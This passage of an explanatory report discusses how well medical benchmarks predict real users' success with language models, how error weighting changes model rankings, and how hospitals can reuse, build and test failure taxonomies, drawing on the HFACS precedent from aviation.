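Bean and colleagues then checked whether a standard test would have predicted the problem. From MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, they took 236 questions about the same conditions. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

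Replacing the participants with a language model that simulated patients didn't work either. The model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed more conditions would have had more chances to be right. The participants also weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users.

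Better exam scores alone won't show whether a model is reliable in a particular field. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model called Darwin became the first to score 100% on MedQA in September 2026. Its developer, OpenEvidence, makes tools for clinicians, who know better than most patients which symptoms to mention. But Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors using a model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

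### The same counts can favour different models

Suppose a hospital avoids all these problems by testing two models on its own work, with its own staff. In 1,000 answers, model A invents something 30 times and leaves out something important 10 times. Model B makes 15 inventions and 20 omissions. Which model is better depends on how much each kind of error matters:

| How errors count | Model A | Model B | Better model |
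|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 30 + 10 = 40 | 15 + 20 = 35 | B |
| Omissions count triple | 30 + 30 = 60 | 15 + 60 = 75 | A |
| Inventions count triple | 90 + 10 = 100 | 45 + 20 = 65 | B |

A makes 15 more inventions than B but 10 fewer omissions, so A is better only if an omission is more than 1.5 times as bad as an invention.

How much weight each type of error should get depends on the job. For consultation notes, inventions may deserve more weight, since the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study rated a larger share of inventions than omissions as major. An intelligence unit looking for signs of an attack might give omissions more weight, since a missing warning is harder to notice than an invented one. A hospital and an intelligence unit could therefore reasonably buy different models based on the same error categories and counts.

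The same thing happens with the current AA-Omniscience scores. Calculating from the published figures, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong. Gemini leads 54 to 46 because the index subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point, which would make the two almost equal, at about 56 and 57. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable would lead by nine points.

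A leaderboard has to use one set of weights for everyone, so its ranking can be wrong for a particular field even if the models would make the same errors there. A hospital can choose its own weights, but errors in the same category can still differ in severity.

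## When can a failure list be reused, and how is a new one built?

A hospital that wants to track its model's mistakes can reuse a general list of failure categories unchanged, build a new list from its own failures, or keep the general list's broad categories and add local ones beneath them.

Reusing a list takes the least work, because someone else has already written and tested the definitions. The hospital can also compare its counts with those of other users. But the categories may be too broad to suggest a fix, and a local failure that has no category may be filed under one that nearly fits. In one test by Cemri and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code tried to fix the same 50 software bugs three times under each of three conditions. It succeeded in 64.0% of attempts with no list, 67.3% when it checked its work against the general MAST list, and 70.7% with a list made from its own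 earlier work. The general list gave half the gain of the custom list, but each increase was only five more successes in 150 attempts.

Building a new list gives categories that suit the local work, but it takes a lot of expert time, as Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate for a legal benchmark suggests. A model can draft a list much faster. AdaMAST typically uses 17 model calls for a first draft, not counting repairs and agreement checks. A hospital would still want clinicians to review the result.

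If every team builds its own failure list, their results also can't be compared. Suppose one hospital reports 20 "chart conflicts" and another reports 12 "stale values" and 9 "mixed-up problems". Nobody can tell which hospital has the safer tool or whether a fix that worked at one would help the other.

Extending a list avoids most of this problem, provided that each local category belongs to exactly one broad category. A hospital could divide omissions into missing allergies, missing test results and missing follow-up, while a law firm divides them into missing exceptions and missing deadlines. Both could still report a total for omissions. Similarly, Cemri and colleagues fixed AdaMAST's three levels (system, role and domain), partly to keep lists for different systems comparable, but let the categories within each level vary.

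The drawback of extending a failure list is that nobody can adjust its broad definitions to suit local needs. If one hospital starts counting unsupported explanations as inventions and another doesn't, their totals for "invention" no longer measure the same thing.

### What counts as a new deployment?

A hospital can't tell whether a failure list will fit just from knowing that it was made for medicine. Arbuzov and colleagues tie a list of failures to a particular deployment, which they call a "patch" and define by eight things. The table lists these, with examples added here for a tool that summarises patient records.

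| Part of the definition | A change at the hospital | A failure that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Records of whole stays replace single consultations | The model reports an old test result as current |
| Formats | A fixed form replaces free text | It puts a correct fact in the wrong box |
| Users | Patients start reading the summaries | It leaves technical terms unexplained |
| Sources | The tool searches the web instead of approved guidelines | It relies on a bad website |
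| Evaluator | New reviewers reject all unsupported additions | Helpful explanations now count as errors |
| Policies | The hospital forbids advice on doses | It refuses to repeat a dose from the record |
| Length of work | The tool also books follow-up appointments | It forgets an earlier step |
| Period | The hospital uses the tool for another year | It follows a guideline that has since changed |

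A change in any of these can make new failures possible, even within the same field. For example, Arbuzov and colleagues treat reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction as a different deployment from reviewing contracts from several.

The eight parts don't include the model or the software around it, and a hospital should probably add both. In Jajodia and colleagues' security investigations, only the Llama models failed mainly by looping. Cemri and colleagues saw failures change as a program rewrote the software of a mathematics agent over 97 rounds. Twelve of the 28 failure categories in use midway had stopped appearing by round 92. Failures tied to particular roles rose from 39.8% of the total in the first 30 rounds to 46.9% in the last 37, as the program added roles.

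The definition is also hard to apply in advance, because a change creates a new deployment only if it alters which failures can occur, and a team can't know that until it checks. It is safer to treat any of these changes as a reason to retest the list than as proof that the list no longer works.

### How many failures does it take to build a list?

Arbuzov and colleagues assume that new categories appear more and more slowly as a team collects failures from one deployment. In their formula, the number of categories found is at most A + σ ln T. Turned around, this gives the smallest number of failures that could reveal q categories:

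T ≥ exp((q − A) / σ)

- T is the number of failures observed.
- q is the number of distinct categories found among them.
- A is the number of categories the formula allows after a single failure.
- σ (sigma) sets how quickly new categories can appear after that.

With σ = 1.85 and A = 0, finding 10 categories takes at least about 220 failures, and finding 15 takes at least about 3,300. Every five additional categories multiply the minimum by exp(5 / 1.85), or about 15. The number of failures a team needs may be higher, and it will grow at the same rate only if the team keeps finding categories about as fast as the formula allows.

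The factor of 15 is also much less certain than it looks, because nobody has measured σ by tracking how a list grows. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated it from the final size of each list. For ErrorAtlas, which has 17 categories, they assumed about 10,000 failures, set A to zero and calculated σ as 17 / ln 10,000 = 1.85. Lists for programming and mathematics gave lower values, down to 0.87. At 0.87, finding five more categories would take over 300 times as many failures.

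Other curves also fit a single end point. Arbuzov and colleagues consider one in which the number of categories grows as a small power of T, as vocabulary grows with the size of a text collection. By their rough figures for that curve, going from 17 categories to 22 would take only two or three times as many failures.

σ also depends on how detailed the categories are. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 agent failures into eight broad categories and 505 detailed groups. The same end-point calculation gives a σ of about 1.2 for the broad categories and 74 for the detailed groups. Finding five more categories would then take about 70 times as many failures at the broad level and 7% more at the detailed level.

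Diminishing returns are more believable than any particular value of σ. In several of Cemri and colleagues' lists, the most common fifth of categories accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of recorded failures. A team will therefore probably find the common categories early and spend most of its later effort on rare ones. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much harm the rare failures do.

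A team can measure its own curve with little extra work by drawing random subsets of 25, 50 and 100 from its labelled failures and counting the categories in each. It should repeat this several times and average the counts to reduce the effect of chance. If the average is still rising quickly between 50 and 100, the team should collect more failures. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, nobody has published such a curve for any list of language model failures.

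The nearest thing is a small test of AdaMAST. Cemri and colleagues took the four lists they had made for TheoremQA's mathematics problems and used each one to guide a program that was improving an agent:

| Traces used | Categories in the list | Problems the final agent solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 17 | 60.0% |
| 20 | 16 | 50.0% |
| 40 | 21 | 56.7% |
| No list | – | about 46.7% |

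More traces mostly produced longer lists, but the agent's score did not rise steadily. The test had only 30 problems, and the best and worst lists were three problems apart. Even the advantage over having no list is doubtful. The agent scored 46.7% without a list here, but that may just have been an unlucky run, since agents improved with free-form criticism and no list averaged 60.0% on TheoremQA in the paper's main experiment.

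A few traces may well be enough for a useful first draft, but they will miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one trace in 100 has a 5% chance of appearing in five traces and a 33% chance of appearing in 40. A list used to help an agent solve more mathematics problems may not need a category for a failure that rare, but a list used in a hospital might.

### Testing and revising a list

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes how to build a list from local failures. Combined with the checks in AdaMAST, the method suggests the following procedure for a hospital that already has a general list:

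1. Draw a random sample of the tool's outputs and have clinicians look for failures.
2. Label each failure with the existing list, without changing any definitions.
3. Count the failures that end up under "other" or in a vague catch-all category.
4. Have a second person label the same failures, and measure agreement (for example, with kappa) for each category.
5. Add categories for failures that keep appearing under "other", split categories whose cases need different fixes, and merge categories that people can't tell apart.
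6. Test the revised list on a new sample.
7. Repeat the process after a change to the deployment, the model or its software.

The sample should include outputs that nobody complained about, since users often don't notice omissions. It also has to be random if the hospital wants to estimate how much the list covers, but a deliberately varied sample is better for finding new categories. Jarmak recommends varying features such as the type of task, the length of the run and the tools involved.

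Like Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, Jarmak counts only one error in a chain of mistakes, the earliest one that materially reduced the chance of success. If an agent plans to change the wrong part of a program, edits that part, runs a test in the wrong place and misreads the result, the reviewer records the faulty plan as the failure. The reviewer checks this choice by asking whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if that step had been correct. At a hospital, a model might open the wrong patient's record and then get the age, diagnosis and drugs wrong. Counting these as three factual errors would hide the error that needs fixing, which is opening the wrong record.

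Jarmak suggests building a new list by reading at least 100 traces and grouping the notes on them into five to ten themes. The number 100 comes from practitioners' advice, and no experiment supports it. A team that builds its own list should still look at public ones. An early version of Jarmak's list left out kinds of failure that dominated the project's traces, even though public lists had related categories.

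Suppose the hospital collects 100 random failures and every one fits the existing list. The list could still be missing something. If a share p of all failures falls outside it, the chance that 100 random failures include none of them is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the list misses no more than about 3% of failures. With 300 failures and none outside the list, the limit drops to about 1%. If five of the 100 failures don't fit the list, the limit is about 10%.

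If 5% of the tool's outputs contain a failure, clinicians will have to review about 2,000 outputs to find the 100 failures this check needs. The 3% also applies only to failures that the reviewers can recognise, and it doesn't measure harm, so the failures missing from the list could include the most dangerous ones. If the hospital adds categories until all 100 failures fit, it needs a new sample before it can repeat the calculation.

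AdaMAST's automatic check is much looser. Besides agreement, it requires only 70% coverage, and it uses five new traces per round. That may be enough to guide an agent's next attempt, but a hospital that stopped at 70% could have 30% of its failures outside the list.

When reviewers disagree, the problem may be with the list. Jarmak gives the example of two qualified reviewers who keep disagreeing about whether the same cases are planning errors or retrieval errors. The definitions may depend on something the trace doesn't show, such as which documents the model had seen. Once the team rewrites a definition, the old agreement figure no longer applies to that category, so reviewers have to label some cases again. The team also needs to keep the original labels to tell whether a later change in the counts came from the tool or the new definition.

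A model can do much of the labelling once the definitions are stable and experts have checked its labels on a separate set of cases. Identifying the cause of a failure is harder. Jarmak describes a 2025 study in which the best automatic method found the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. A later method found the step in 36.2% of cases. Current models may do better, but a hospital should test them before assuming so.

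Revision more often shortens a list than lengthens it. Cemri and colleagues had records of the first revision for 32 AdaMAST lists. Of these, 21 got shorter, nine stayed the same length and two grew.

### A precedent from aviation

Health care has already borrowed a failure list from another field, although that list covers people's errors rather than those of language models. Shappell and Wiegmann created the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to investigate aviation accidents. It has 19 categories on four levels:

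- Unsafe acts, such as a pilot's wrong decision.
- Preconditions for unsafe acts, such as tiredness or poor communication.
- Unsafe supervision, such as inadequate training.
- Organisational influences, such as a shortage of staff or equipment.

HFACS appealed to hospitals partly because it made investigations comparable. In *The Human Factors Analysis Classification System (HFACS) Applied to Health Care*, Diller, Helmrich and colleagues (2014) describe using it to investigate 105 serious events over two years. Most hospitals investigated such events with root cause analysis, which Diller and colleagues considered neither standardised nor reliable between organisations.

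In *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues tested HFACS on 1,137 disruptions to work at a Florida trauma centre. They kept all four levels and all 19 categories and made only small changes to the wording. For example, "crew resource management" became "communication, coordination, and planning", and "personal readiness" became "fitness for duty". Some of the published definitions still mention aircrew and flying at night.

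Preparing the raters took more work than preparing the list. Three graduate students in human factors trained on HFACS for two days, then learned about trauma teams, terms and equipment. They classified 50 events together and 100 separately, then discussed their disagreements before classifying the rest.

The three raters agreed fairly well. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.68 over all the events and 0.76 among the seven categories of preconditions. All three raters thought that 993 events could be classified, and they chose the same category for 742 of them (75%).

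But the categories were often too broad to suggest a fix. About 60% of the preconditions fell under "communication, coordination, and planning", which included unclear messages, unanswered questions and absent staff. A hospital would deal with each of these differently, so a local layer would help most in this category.

HFACS has had less success in air traffic control, a field much closer to aviation. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, found low agreement when air traffic controllers and human factors specialists applied it to military incidents. The raters' training and the quality of the incident reports may therefore matter more than how similar the two fields are. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016) found the system reliable but concluded that training could be improved. Raters were slightly more consistent with their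 own earlier choices than with one another.

Using the same levels doesn't make the counts comparable either. Carr's *A content analysis of contributory factors reported in serious incident investigation reports* applied a modified HFACS to 126 reports from a group of British hospitals and found that unsafe actions were the most common level. In the trauma centre, 92% of the classified events were preconditions and 8% were unsafe acts. The British reports covered serious incidents, while the observers in Florida wrote down anything that disrupted the work, including phone calls and a lack of space, so the difference doesn't mean that the British staff made more mistakes.

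Health care now has several versions of HFACS. Carr adjusted the categories to fit the reports. *A novel framework for human factors analysis and classification system* (Jalali, Habibi and colleagues, 2024) used an expert panel to develop another version for medical errors. A third version, HFACS-Healthcare, keeps the four original levels. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* applied it and four other classification systems to a failure of heart monitoring. Two hospitals that both use "HFACS" may therefore have different categories, which brings back some of the inconsistency that Diller and colleagues had hoped to remove.
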